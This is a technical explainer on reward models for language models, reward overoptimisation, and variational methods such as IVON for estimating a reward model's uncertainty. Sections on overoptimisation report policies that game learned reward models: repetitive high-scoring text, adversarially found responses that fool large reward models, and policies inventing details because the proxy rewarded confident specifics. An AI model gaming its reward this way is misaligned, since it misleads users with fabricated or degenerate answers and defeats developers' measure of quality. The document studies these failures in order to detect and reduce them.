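# Variational learning for large neural networks and the uncertainty of reward models

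## Weight uncertainty, reward models and how uncertainty is scored

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates the response's quality. Developers train it on comparisons in which people or other AI systems pick the better of two responses. They use the scores to select a language model's answers or to train the language model itself. The score doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it, so a familiar kind of response can receive the same score as one unlike anything in the training comparisons.

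In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained a language model for a long time against a learned reward model and then asked it to name a company that gives back to the community. Its answer kept repeating phrases about ensuring quality, compliance and integrity. The reward model scored the answer at 7.1, while a larger reward model, used as the standard of true quality, scored it at −0.9. Their models were small, but large reward models also give high scores to poor responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to search for poor, unfamiliar responses with high scores, and it found some that fooled Nemotron 340B and other large reward models.

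Variational learning is one way to estimate the uncertainty of such a score. It learns a probability distribution over settings of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, whereas ordinary training produces a single setting. A user can then check how much the score varies across settings. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, argued that the approach works for large networks, contrary to a long-held belief among researchers. Their optimizer, IVON, learns a variance for every weight with nearly the same amount of computation as Adam, a standard optimizer. The value of variational learning for reward models depends on whether the training works, whether the learned variances are right, and whether right variances would be enough to catch the errors that do harm.

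### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small final layer to a pretrained language model. This layer maps the network's internal representation of the prompt and response to a single number (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*).

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to choices. If two responses have rewards r1 and r2, the probability that a rater prefers response 1 is

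p = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log p over the comparisons, where p is the probability of the rater's choice.

Only the difference between rewards enters the formula. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score has no natural zero. The probability p also describes how a rater's choice would vary if r1 and r2 were correct, and it carries no information about whether they are. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, make this point about all single-number reward models of the Bradley–Terry kind. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for the whole procedure of learning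 a reward from comparisons and training a language model on it.)

### Optimising against the score

Developers put the scores to work in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model's weights stay as they were. In policy training, reinforcement learning changes those weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The language model in this role is the policy, π, and the usual objective is to maximise

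average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, normally the policy before this stage of training. The KL coefficient τ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, with a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) for n = 256.

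Both procedures favour responses with high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Policy training also makes the scores less reliable, as Zhang and colleagues stress, because the policy's responses become less like those in the comparisons the reward model learned from. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

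Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of the effect. Human judgement was too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as the better one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on nine tenths of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

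The proxy score went on climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and falls with further selection. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from its start. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they thought this result might depend on their settings.

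Their analysis includes a case where the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Selecting responses by proxy score then partly selects for noise, so the expected gain in gold score is only a fraction Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the gain in proxy score. That fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise cannot make the expected gold score fall. The measured gold-score curves did fall, so the errors must have had some other structure. An error bar of equal width on every response would not help, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A useful uncertainty estimate has to be larger on the responses where the reward model is wrong.

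Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which the proxy exceeds the true reward by the same constant everywhere. Its values are wrong, but it still ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-n selection with it does no damage at any n.

Overoptimisation has persisted in newer models, though in a milder form. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of similar size, with a KL penalty. They used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off, whereas it had fallen in the experiments of Gao and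 colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the KL penalty.

They also asked the policies about studies, towns and companies that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy, which gave higher scores to confident specifics, invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, though the same models had already done so in 83% and 95% of cases before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the Llama proxy invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither proxy checked facts, and each policy moved towards the mistakes that its proxy rewarded.

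More data is the obvious remedy, but it works slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived, and then tested, a law in which the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is large enough not to bind, squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, multiplies the achievable gain by about 1.4. Their data cannot settle the exact form, since for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fits about as well as its square root. They do exclude growth in proportion to M or to √M. Fresh comparisons on the policy's latest responses help as well, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)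 describes diminishing gains from each round of retraining. If developers cannot afford to remove the errors with data, an estimate of where they lie becomes valuable. One could, for instance, use a pessimistic reward, a score lowered in proportion to its uncertainty.

### A distribution over weights

Many settings of the weights fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well but disagree on other inputs. The posterior is the probability distribution over weights given the training data. It gives more probability to settings that fit the data and agree with the prior, the distribution assumed beforehand. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it. The simplest approximation in common use is the diagonal, or mean-field, Gaussian, which has one mean and one variance for each weight and no correlations between weights.

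Such a distribution yields predictions by sampling, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes for IVON. One draws a complete set of weights, called a weight sample, runs the network with it, and repeats this with new draws. Averaging the outputs, known as posterior averaging, gives the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty. Three weight samples might score a familiar response at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an unfamiliar one at 7.1, 0.4 and −2.3. However, the sampled networks are not guaranteed to give such different scores to the unfamiliar response. Whether they do depends on how good the approximation is.

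Two kinds of uncertainty can make it hard to predict which of two responses a rater will prefer. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. For example, if half of all raters prefer the shorter of two sound summaries and half prefer the more complete one, the next rater's choice can't be predicted better than chance, even after a million comparisons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, so more data would reduce it. For example, any specialist in Hungarian contract law might prefer the same one of two answers to a question in that field, but a reward model may fail to predict which one if its training comparisons contained no law and no Hungarian.

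A reward model with a single setting of weights might give a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Weight samples can separate them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, uses a standard decomposition of the variance of the rater's choice:

total = variance of p across weight samples + average of p(1 − p).

The variance of p across weight samples is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part. If every weight sample gives p = 0.5 for the summaries, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half the samples give 0.05 for the legal answers and half give 0.95, the epistemic part is 0.2025 and the aleatoric part is 0.0475. In both cases the total is 0.25 and posterior averaging returns 0.5, so a user who keeps only the averaged probability can't tell the two cases apart.

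The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on whether the true reward is assumed to be fixed. *RewardUQ* follows the common assumption that each response has one fixed true reward and that all the noise comes from the rater's choice, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Other researchers let the reward vary too, with a variance that the network predicts for each response. Part of the uncertainty about a reward is then aleatoric, and more comparisons would not reduce that part.

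### Rival methods, and LoRA

Variational learning competes with several other ways of obtaining a spread of predictions.

- **Deep ensembles.** The developer trains several networks from different random starting points and measures their disagreement. The cost grows with the number of networks.
- **MC dropout.** Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards, so that repeated runs on the same input give different outputs.
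- **SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian). This method records the weights that the optimizer passes through late in training and fits a Gaussian to them.
- **The Laplace approximation.** Training proceeds as usual. Afterwards one measures the curvature of the loss around the final weights and places a Gaussian there, narrow in directions where the loss bends sharply and wide where it is flat.

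The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so two reward models can agree on every comparison even if one scores every response 5 points higher. In an ensemble, the raw spread of their scores would then look like strong disagreement. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* therefore include a training penalty that pulls each member's scores towards zero.

All these methods take less computation if fewer weights need a distribution. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix W of a layer fixed and learns an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536 at rank 8. Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights of a reward model. The uncertainty covers only the fine-tuning, because the method treats the original weights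 as known exactly.

### How to score an uncertainty estimate

Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher reward to the response the rater preferred. It doesn't measure confidence, so a wrong prediction made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%.

Negative log-likelihood, the training loss computed on held-out data, takes confidence into account. If a model gives the wrong one of two answers a probability of 0.6, its loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92. If it gives that answer a probability of 0.99, its loss is 4.6. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The same two mistakes score 0.36 and 0.98, so the Brier score penalizes extreme errors less severely. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected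 score only by giving the true probability. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Brier score for training reward models when raters also report how confident they are.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the comparisons that a calibrated model puts at 0.8, it gets 80% right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability and computes

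ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|.

The best possible ECE is zero, but a model can easily reach it without any skill. If each pair is counted in both orders, as *RewardUQ* recommends, a model that gives 0.5 for every comparison has an ECE of zero. The Brier score does penalize this model, which gets 0.25 where a perfect model would get zero.

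A more serious weakness of ECE for reward models is that it averages over whatever data the evaluator chose. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.9 on 10,000 ordinary comparisons and is right on 9,000 of them. Its ECE is zero. Now add 100 comparisons in which one response is the kind of repetitive text that Yang and colleagues found. The model again gives 0.9 but is right on only 10. Over the full set, the ECE is still below 0.01, yet best-of-n selection with a large n, or a long run of policy training, would favour exactly these repetitive responses. The methods in *RewardUQ* all had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. However, RewardBench's comparisons do not come from policies optimised against those models, and the study deliberately left such optimisation out.

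To test whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measure how well the uncertainty separates them. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so multiplying every uncertainty by ten leaves it unchanged. It cannot show whether the uncertainties have the right size, which matters when they are subtracted from a reward. The result also depends on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. A fluent answer that exploits an error in the reward model may be much harder to detect than text in a language absent from training.

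## The variational objective and why direct optimisation failed at scale

Variational learning chooses its distribution over weights, q, from a family simple enough to compute with, such as the diagonal Gaussians. Shen and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

L(q) = λ · E_q[average loss] + KL(q ‖ prior).

E_q[average loss] is the training loss averaged over weight samples from q. For a reward model, the training loss is the mean of −log p over the comparisons. Minimising this term alone would shrink q onto the single best weight setting, since any spread around a minimum raises the loss. The KL divergence counteracts this because it grows as q moves away from the prior or becomes much narrower than the prior. The effective sample size λ sets how much the data count relative to the prior.

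In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, Graves (2011) interprets the two terms as the length of a message. If λ is the number of training examples N, the first term is the number of nats needed to transmit the training labels using a network whose weights are drawn from q. The KL term is the number of nats needed to transmit those weights to someone who knows only the prior. Specifying a weight more precisely takes more nats, so it is worthwhile only if it saves at least as many on the labels.

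The objective coincides with standard variational inference if λ = N and the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of a proper probability. In that case

L(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log p(data),

and since log p(data) doesn't depend on q, the minimum is the member of the family closest to the posterior by this divergence. The Bradley–Terry loss meets the second condition. With another λ, or a loss that corresponds to no probability, the same formula defines a generalised method, and Shen and colleagues use "variational learning" for the general case. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, multiply the KL term by a temperature T between 0 and 1, which amounts to setting λ = N/T. At T = 1 this is standard inference. As T approaches 0 the KL term disappears and only the expected loss remains.

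### The optimum for one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its average loss is a parabola with its minimum at w* and curvature h:

average loss = ½ h (w − w*)² + constant.

Let q be a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, and let the prior be a Gaussian with mean 0 and precision s (precision is one over the variance). The average of (w − w*)² under q is (m − w*)² + σ², so the objective becomes

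L = ½ λh [(m − w*)² + σ²] + ½ s (m² + σ²) − log σ + constant.

The derivative with respect to σ is λhσ + sσ − 1/σ. It equals zero when σ² = 1/(λh + s). With δ = s/λ, the prior precision divided by the effective sample size, this is

σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ)).

The same calculation for the mean gives m = w* · h/(h + δ).

With λ = 1000 and δ = 0.001, the prior has a standard deviation of 1. A weight with h = 0.5 then has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.045 and a mean within 0.2% of w*. A weight with h = 0.001 keeps a standard deviation of about 0.71, and its mean moves only halfway from the prior mean to w*. Weights that the data barely constrain therefore stay uncertain. A hundred times as much data, with the same prior, would reduce the two standard deviations to about 0.0045 and 0.10.

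Variational learning could expose an unreliable reward by showing which weights the training data barely constrain. For example, a weight might matter only for Hungarian legal text, in a reward model whose comparisons contain almost none. Moving the weight hardly changes the training loss, so h is close to zero and the variance stays close to the prior's. If the weight multiplies a feature with the value 2 on some Hungarian answer, a standard deviation of 0.71 in the weight contributes a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the score. A well-constrained weight would contribute only 0.09. However, the formula treats each weight separately, and several theoretical studies have questioned whether diagonal Gaussians can give the right uncertainty for a whole network's predictions.

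A similar formula holds for real networks, whose loss is not a parabola. Graves uses the fact that the derivative of the expected loss with respect to σ² is half the curvature averaged over q. At the optimum, h is therefore the average curvature across weight samples, whereas the Laplace approximation uses the curvature only at the point where training ended.

### Graves and Bayes by Backprop

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed variational inference for neural networks in 1993, but for years it was limited to very simple networks because researchers tried to solve the integrals over q by hand. Graves replaced the integrals with sampling. His method draws a set of weights from q for each training example and computes the gradient of the loss there by backpropagation. The average of these gradients gives the direction in which to move the means. Moving the variances requires the curvature,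 which takes a lot of computation, so Graves substituted the average of the squared gradients. This substitution is exact if the network models the data perfectly and approximate otherwise.

He tested the method on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, with a speech-recognition network of 139,536 weights. The method got 23.8% of the phonemes wrong, against 27.1% for ordinary training and 25.4% for training with noise of one fixed size on every weight. But it needed 384 passes through the data, where ordinary training needed 44, and its error curves were noisier.

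Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed the approximation in the variance gradient. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, relies on the reparameterisation trick. The difficulty with differentiating E_q[loss] is that the samples come from a distribution that itself depends on m and σ. The trick moves the randomness into a variable with a fixed distribution. One draws ε from a standard normal distribution and sets

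w = m + σε.

For a given ε, the weight is now an ordinary function of m and σ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, the gradient with respect to m is g, and the gradient with respect to σ is gε. Each update takes four steps:

1. Draw an ε for every weight and compute w = m + σε.
2. Run the network with these weights on a minibatch, a small random batch of training examples, and backpropagate to obtain g.
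3. Add the derivatives of the KL term to g and to gε.
4. Take one gradient step on the means and another on the standard deviations.

Blundell and colleagues keep σ positive by writing it as log(1 + exp(u)) and training u. The product gε reflects the loss's curvature, because on a sharply curved loss a sample above the mean tends to have a higher gradient than one below it. For the parabola, the average of gε is exactly hσ.

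On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network of 2.4 million weights trained this way misclassified 1.32% of the test digits, compared with 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for plain training. That result required a prior that mixed a wide and a narrow Gaussian. With a single Gaussian, the error was 2.04%, worse than plain training.

The learned standard deviations did carry information about which weights mattered. When Blundell and colleagues set to zero the 95% of a trained network's weights with the smallest means relative to their standard deviations, its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. But this tests how the method ranks the weights, so a method that made every standard deviation three times too large would do just as well.

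### Why the direct approach fell behind

Osawa and colleagues later tried Bayes by Backprop on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With LeNet-5, a small, old network, it reached 64.6% accuracy after 800 passes through the data, while Adam reached 67.7% after 210. They could not train the larger AlexNet or ResNet-18 with Bayes by Backprop.

Results on MNIST digits gave researchers reason to keep trying variational inference. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods on digits that were rotated or shifted. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly altered ones. But on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, deep ensembles performed best on altered images.

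Direct optimisation failed at scale partly because of memory. A diagonal Gaussian has two numbers per weight, and Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* that an adaptive optimiser needs separate state for each. Adam stores two running averages for every number it trains, so ordinary training stores three numbers per weight and direct variational training stores six.

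The gradients were also very noisy. In the one-weight example with h = 0.5 and σ = 0.045, if the mean is still 0.5 away from w*, the useful part of gε is its average, hσ, or about 0.022. The standard deviation of gε across draws of ε is about 0.25, eleven times as large. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would require averaging well over a hundred draws.

Larger minibatches don't solve this problem if every example in the minibatch uses the same weight sample. An unlucky draw then distorts all the examples' gradients together. For a minibatch of M examples, the variance of the average gradient is

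(1/M) · variance + (1 − 1/M) · covariance,

where the covariance is between the gradients of two examples. If the variance is 1 and the covariance 0.1, raising M from 10 to 1,000 only reduces the total from 0.19 to about 0.10. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, removed the covariance by sampling each layer's outputs separately for every example, instead of sampling its weights. Since a sum of independent Gaussian weights times fixed inputs is itself Gaussian, one can draw the sum directly. The variance then falls in proportion to 1/M.

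Finally, a plain gradient step is the wrong size for most weights. The objective's curvature along a mean is λ(h + δ), which is 501 for the sharp weight in the example and 2 for the flat one. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the step size exceeds 2/501. At a step size of 1/501, the sharp weight reaches its optimum in one step without noise, while the flat weight needs about 170 steps to cover half the distance. Adam's separate step sizes reduce this problem, but they account for the extra memory, and they don't use σ, which already indicates how far a weight can safely move.

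The activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit of a network, also matters. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) found that it strongly affected both the convergence of variational training and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

### Natural gradients: VON and VOGN

A change of 0.1 in the mean is more than two standard deviations for the sharp weight but only a seventh of one for the flat weight. Natural-gradient methods take this into account by measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution q. For a diagonal Gaussian, the result is simple. The step on each mean is multiplied by that weight's variance, and the variance itself follows from a running average of the curvature. Khan and colleagues derived the following updates, which they named Variational Online Newton, or VON:

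- h ← (1 − α) h + α ĥ
- m ← m − α (g + δm) / (h + δ)
- σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

Here g and ĥ are the gradient and curvature of the average loss, estimated on a minibatch at a weight sample, and α is the step size. The last line is the one-weight optimum with the running average in place of the true curvature. In the example, with exact values and α = 1, a single update takes both the sharp and the flat weight to their optima. The vector h sets the step sizes and also gives the variances, so the standard deviations don't need a separate optimizer.

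VON can fail on neural networks because their losses bend downwards in some directions. ĥ is negative in those directions, and a negative h can produce a negative variance. In Variational Online Gauss–Newton (VOGN), Khan and colleagues therefore returned to Graves's substitution and replaced ĥ with the average of the squared gradients of the individual examples. This average is never negative, so the variances stay positive.

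Adam also keeps an average of squared gradients, but it averages over the minibatch before squaring. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3, Adam's square is 0 and VOGN's is 9. Khan and colleagues proved that the expected value of Adam's square lies between VOGN's estimate and the square of the full-dataset gradient, and that it moves towards the square of the full-dataset gradient as the minibatch grows. Near a minimum, the full-dataset gradient is almost zero. With a minibatch of 100 from a large dataset, Adam's square is then only about a hundredth of VOGN's, which can make the standard deviations up to ten times larger. Khan and colleagues also ran a test on logistic regression, which is simple enough that they could compute the best diagonal Gaussian. VOGN with one example per minibatch came close to that Gaussian. Vadam, a variant that uses Adam's squares, did worse with larger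 minibatches.

Osawa and colleagues took VOGN to ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-18 on 128 graphics processors for 90 passes through the data, with these results on the validation images:

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | ECE | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (plain stochastic gradient descent) | 67.8% | 1.38 | 0.067 | 44 |
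| Adam | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.064 | 44 |
| MC dropout | 65.6% | 1.43 | 0.012 | 46 |
| VOGN | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 | 76 |

VOGN was about as accurate as standard training, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was less than half that of Adam or SGD. MC dropout had a still lower ECE, but only after what Osawa and colleagues describe as excessive tuning of the dropout rate. The evidence on unfamiliar inputs was weaker. When they showed images from other datasets to networks trained on CIFAR-10, no method consistently had the best AUROC across network designs.

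VOGN takes extra time because it must square each example's gradient before summing, while deep-learning software adds up the gradients of a minibatch as it computes them. This raised the time per pass by about 70% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, VOGN took 2.6 to 4.4 times as long per pass as Adam, depending on the network.

VOGN also needed several adjustments to train stably. Osawa and colleagues started with a temperature of about 0.1 and raised it to 1 during training. They multiplied N by 5 on ImageNet to allow for the cropped and mirrored copies of each image. They also added a damping constant γ to the curvature, which changes the variance to 1/(λ(h + δ + γ)) and prevents very large steps and very noisy weights. Shen and colleagues object that damping departs from the Bayesian framework. Damping removes uncertainty mainly from the weights that the data constrain least. In the one-weight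 example, setting γ = 0.01 barely changes the standard deviation of the sharp weight but reduces that of the flat weight from 0.71 to 0.29.

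## How the IVON optimizer learns a variance for every weight

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) changes VOGN in two ways. It estimates curvature from the single minibatch gradient that deep-learning software already computes, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for each example. It also keeps the variances positive without replacing the curvature with squared gradients. Both ideas come from *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule* by Lin, Schmidt and Khan (2020). According to *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2*, a post by team-approx-bayes, the group behind IVON, a simple implementation of the method won a NeurIPS competition on approximate inference in 2021. The group then spent two years finding settings that worked on most popular benchmarks.

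### The update, line by line

IVON stores three numbers for each weight: the mean m, a running average g of the gradient, and a running average h of the curvature. At the start, m is the network's usual initial weight, g is zero, h is a constant h0, and λ is normally the number of training examples. Algorithm 1 of Shen and colleagues then repeats these steps, where ℓ is the average loss on a minibatch and t counts the steps:

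1. Draw a weight sample θ = m + σε, with ε from a standard normal distribution, and compute the gradient ĝ of ℓ at θ.
2. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ (θ − m) / σ².
3. Update the momentum: g ← β1 g + (1 − β1) ĝ.
4. Update the curvature: h ← β2 h + (1 − β2) ĥ + ½ (1 − β2)² (h − ĥ)² / (h + δ).
5. Correct the momentum for its start at zero: ḡ = g / (1 − β1^t).
6. Update the mean: m ← m − α (ḡ + δm) / (h + δ).
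7. Update the standard deviation: σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ)).

Step 1 perturbs all the weights together and runs the network forwards and backwards once with the perturbed weights. Steps 2 to 7 are simple arithmetic on each weight separately. The momentum in step 3 smooths the gradient over recent minibatches. With β1 = 0.9, g is a tenth of the gradient after the first iteration, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 in step 5 restores its full size. The curvature average doesn't need this correction because it starts at h0 instead of zero. In step 6, the term δm pulls the mean towards zero, as weight decay does in ordinary training. Step 7 is the formula for the one-weight optimum, with the running average h in place of the exact curvature.

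An optional line at the start multiplies the learning rate α by h0 + δ. While h is close to h0, this factor cancels the division in step 6, so the first steps have the same size as those of plain gradient descent with momentum.

### Comparison with Adam

Adam also keeps two running averages for each weight, and *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) shows that the two algorithms match almost line by line. It attributes the differences essentially to the expectation in the variational objective. Adam minimises the loss at one setting of the weights, while IVON minimises the average loss over a distribution of weights, which it estimates with a random draw.

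| | Adam | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Where it computes the gradient | At the current weights | At a weight sample around m |
| What the second average tracks | ĝ², the squared gradient | ĝ (θ − m)/σ², an estimate of curvature |
| How the second average stays positive | Squares cannot be negative | An added correction term |
| What divides the gradient | The square root of the second average | h + δ, without a square root |
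| What training returns | One weight setting | A mean and a variance for each weight |

Without a square root over h, the IVON step resembles Newton's method, which uses curvature to estimate how far away the minimum is. For the loss θ² at θ = 1, the gradient and the curvature are both 2. Ignoring δ, an IVON step with α = 1 and the correct h subtracts 2/2 and lands on the minimum. If the loss is 100θ², the gradient and the curvature are both 200, and the step again lands on the minimum. Adam divides the gradient by a typical gradient size, so its first step has length α on both losses, however far away the minimum is.

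The square root also protects Adam from sudden large gradients. With the common settings β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, a single huge gradient after a period of small ones moves a weight by at most about 3.2α, because that gradient also increases the denominator. IVON's estimate of h responds much more slowly, so a gradient 100 times the usual size contributes about 100 times the usual movement. Clipping, which caps the size of gradients or updates, is therefore more important for IVON. team-approx-bayes lists it among practical measures for large-scale training, and it is particularly useful for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

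### Why the curvature estimate is right on average

The estimate in step 2 uses only a gradient, although curvature is a second derivative. Integration by parts explains why it works. If q is a Gaussian density with mean m and variance σ², its derivative is

q′(θ) = −q(θ) (θ − m)/σ².

The average of the estimate over many draws is therefore

E_q[ℓ′(θ)(θ − m)/σ²] = −∫ ℓ′(θ) q′(θ) dθ = ∫ ℓ″(θ) q(θ) dθ = E_q[ℓ″(θ)].

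The second equality follows from integration by parts. The boundary term vanishes because the Gaussian density falls towards zero much faster than the gradient of any ordinary loss grows. The result, often called Stein's identity, gives the average curvature across weight samples, which the optimal variance depends on.

Since (θ − m)/σ² equals ε/σ, the estimate is the product gε from Bayes by Backprop divided by σ. IVON averages the estimate over many steps and computes σ directly from the average, instead of taking a gradient step on σ.

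In a network, the draws for all the other weights also change this weight's gradient. Their effects average to zero because the draws are independent, but they make each estimate noisier. Minibatches don't bias the estimate either, since a minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average. VOGN's squared gradients lack this property, so VOGN needs each example's gradient separately.

The estimate works even when the loss has kinks, where the second derivative doesn't exist. Lin and colleagues used it to approximate a Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp ridge. Averaging over the Gaussian smooths the ridge, so the estimate needs only the gradients on either side of it.

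### One weight, and why β2 must be close to 1

An unbiased estimate can still be very inaccurate on any one draw. The loss θ² from the earlier example has a true curvature of 2. If m = 1, h = 1, δ = 0.01 and λ = 1000, the variance is 1/(1000 × 1.01), so σ is about 0.0315.

A draw one standard deviation above the mean gives θ = 1.0315 and a gradient of 2.063. Dividing the gradient by σ gives a curvature estimate of +65.6. A draw one standard deviation below the mean gives θ = 0.9685, a gradient of 1.937 and an estimate of −61.6. The two estimates average to exactly 2, although each is far from 2 and the second has the wrong sign.

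Writing out the estimate shows where the noise comes from:

ĥ = 2mε/σ + 2ε².

The second term contains the information about curvature, and its average is 2. The first term averages to zero, but at m = 1 its standard deviation is about 64, because it divides the slope of the loss by the small number σ. At the minimum, where m = 0, the first term disappears and the standard deviation of the estimate falls to 2.8. The noise rarely falls this low in real training, because different minibatches give different gradients even at the minimum of the full loss, and dividing by σ magnifies those differences too.

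IVON therefore has to average over many steps. Each update gives the new estimate a share 1 − β2, so h reflects roughly the last 1/(1 − β2) steps. If σ stays fixed and the correction term is left out for the moment, the noise in h for this weight is as follows:

| β2 | Steps in the average, roughly | Standard deviation of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 14.6 |
| 0.999, a common setting for Adam | 1,000 | 1.4 |
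| 0.99995 | 20,000 | 0.3 |

When the true curvature is 2, only the last value gives a usable estimate. Adam can use a shorter average because squared gradients are never negative and vary less relative to their mean. team-approx-bayes also warns that smaller transformers can diverge if β2 is too low.

### The positivity correction

If the true curvature is small or negative, even a long average can fall below zero, so VON could produce negative variances. The last term of step 4 prevents this.

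With β2 = 0.9, the low draw in the example would send h to

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−61.6) ≈ −5.3.

The correction adds ½ × 0.1² × (62.6)² / 1.01, or about 19.4, and brings h to +14.1.

Lin and colleagues derive the term from the geometry of Gaussian distributions. An ordinary natural-gradient step moves h + δ along a straight line, which can cross zero. The natural path for a precision is a curve that never reaches zero. If x is the ordinary step divided by the current value, the curve multiplies h + δ by exp(x). A straight-line step keeps only the first two terms of the exponential, 1 + x. The correction adds the next one:

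exp(x) ≈ 1 + x + ½x².

The right-hand side is never below ½, so h + δ can at most halve in one step, and σ can grow by a factor of at most √2. Lin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Gaussians with full correlations between weights. In IVON, h itself can be slightly negative, but the guarantee covers h + δ, and the variance requires only that this sum be positive.

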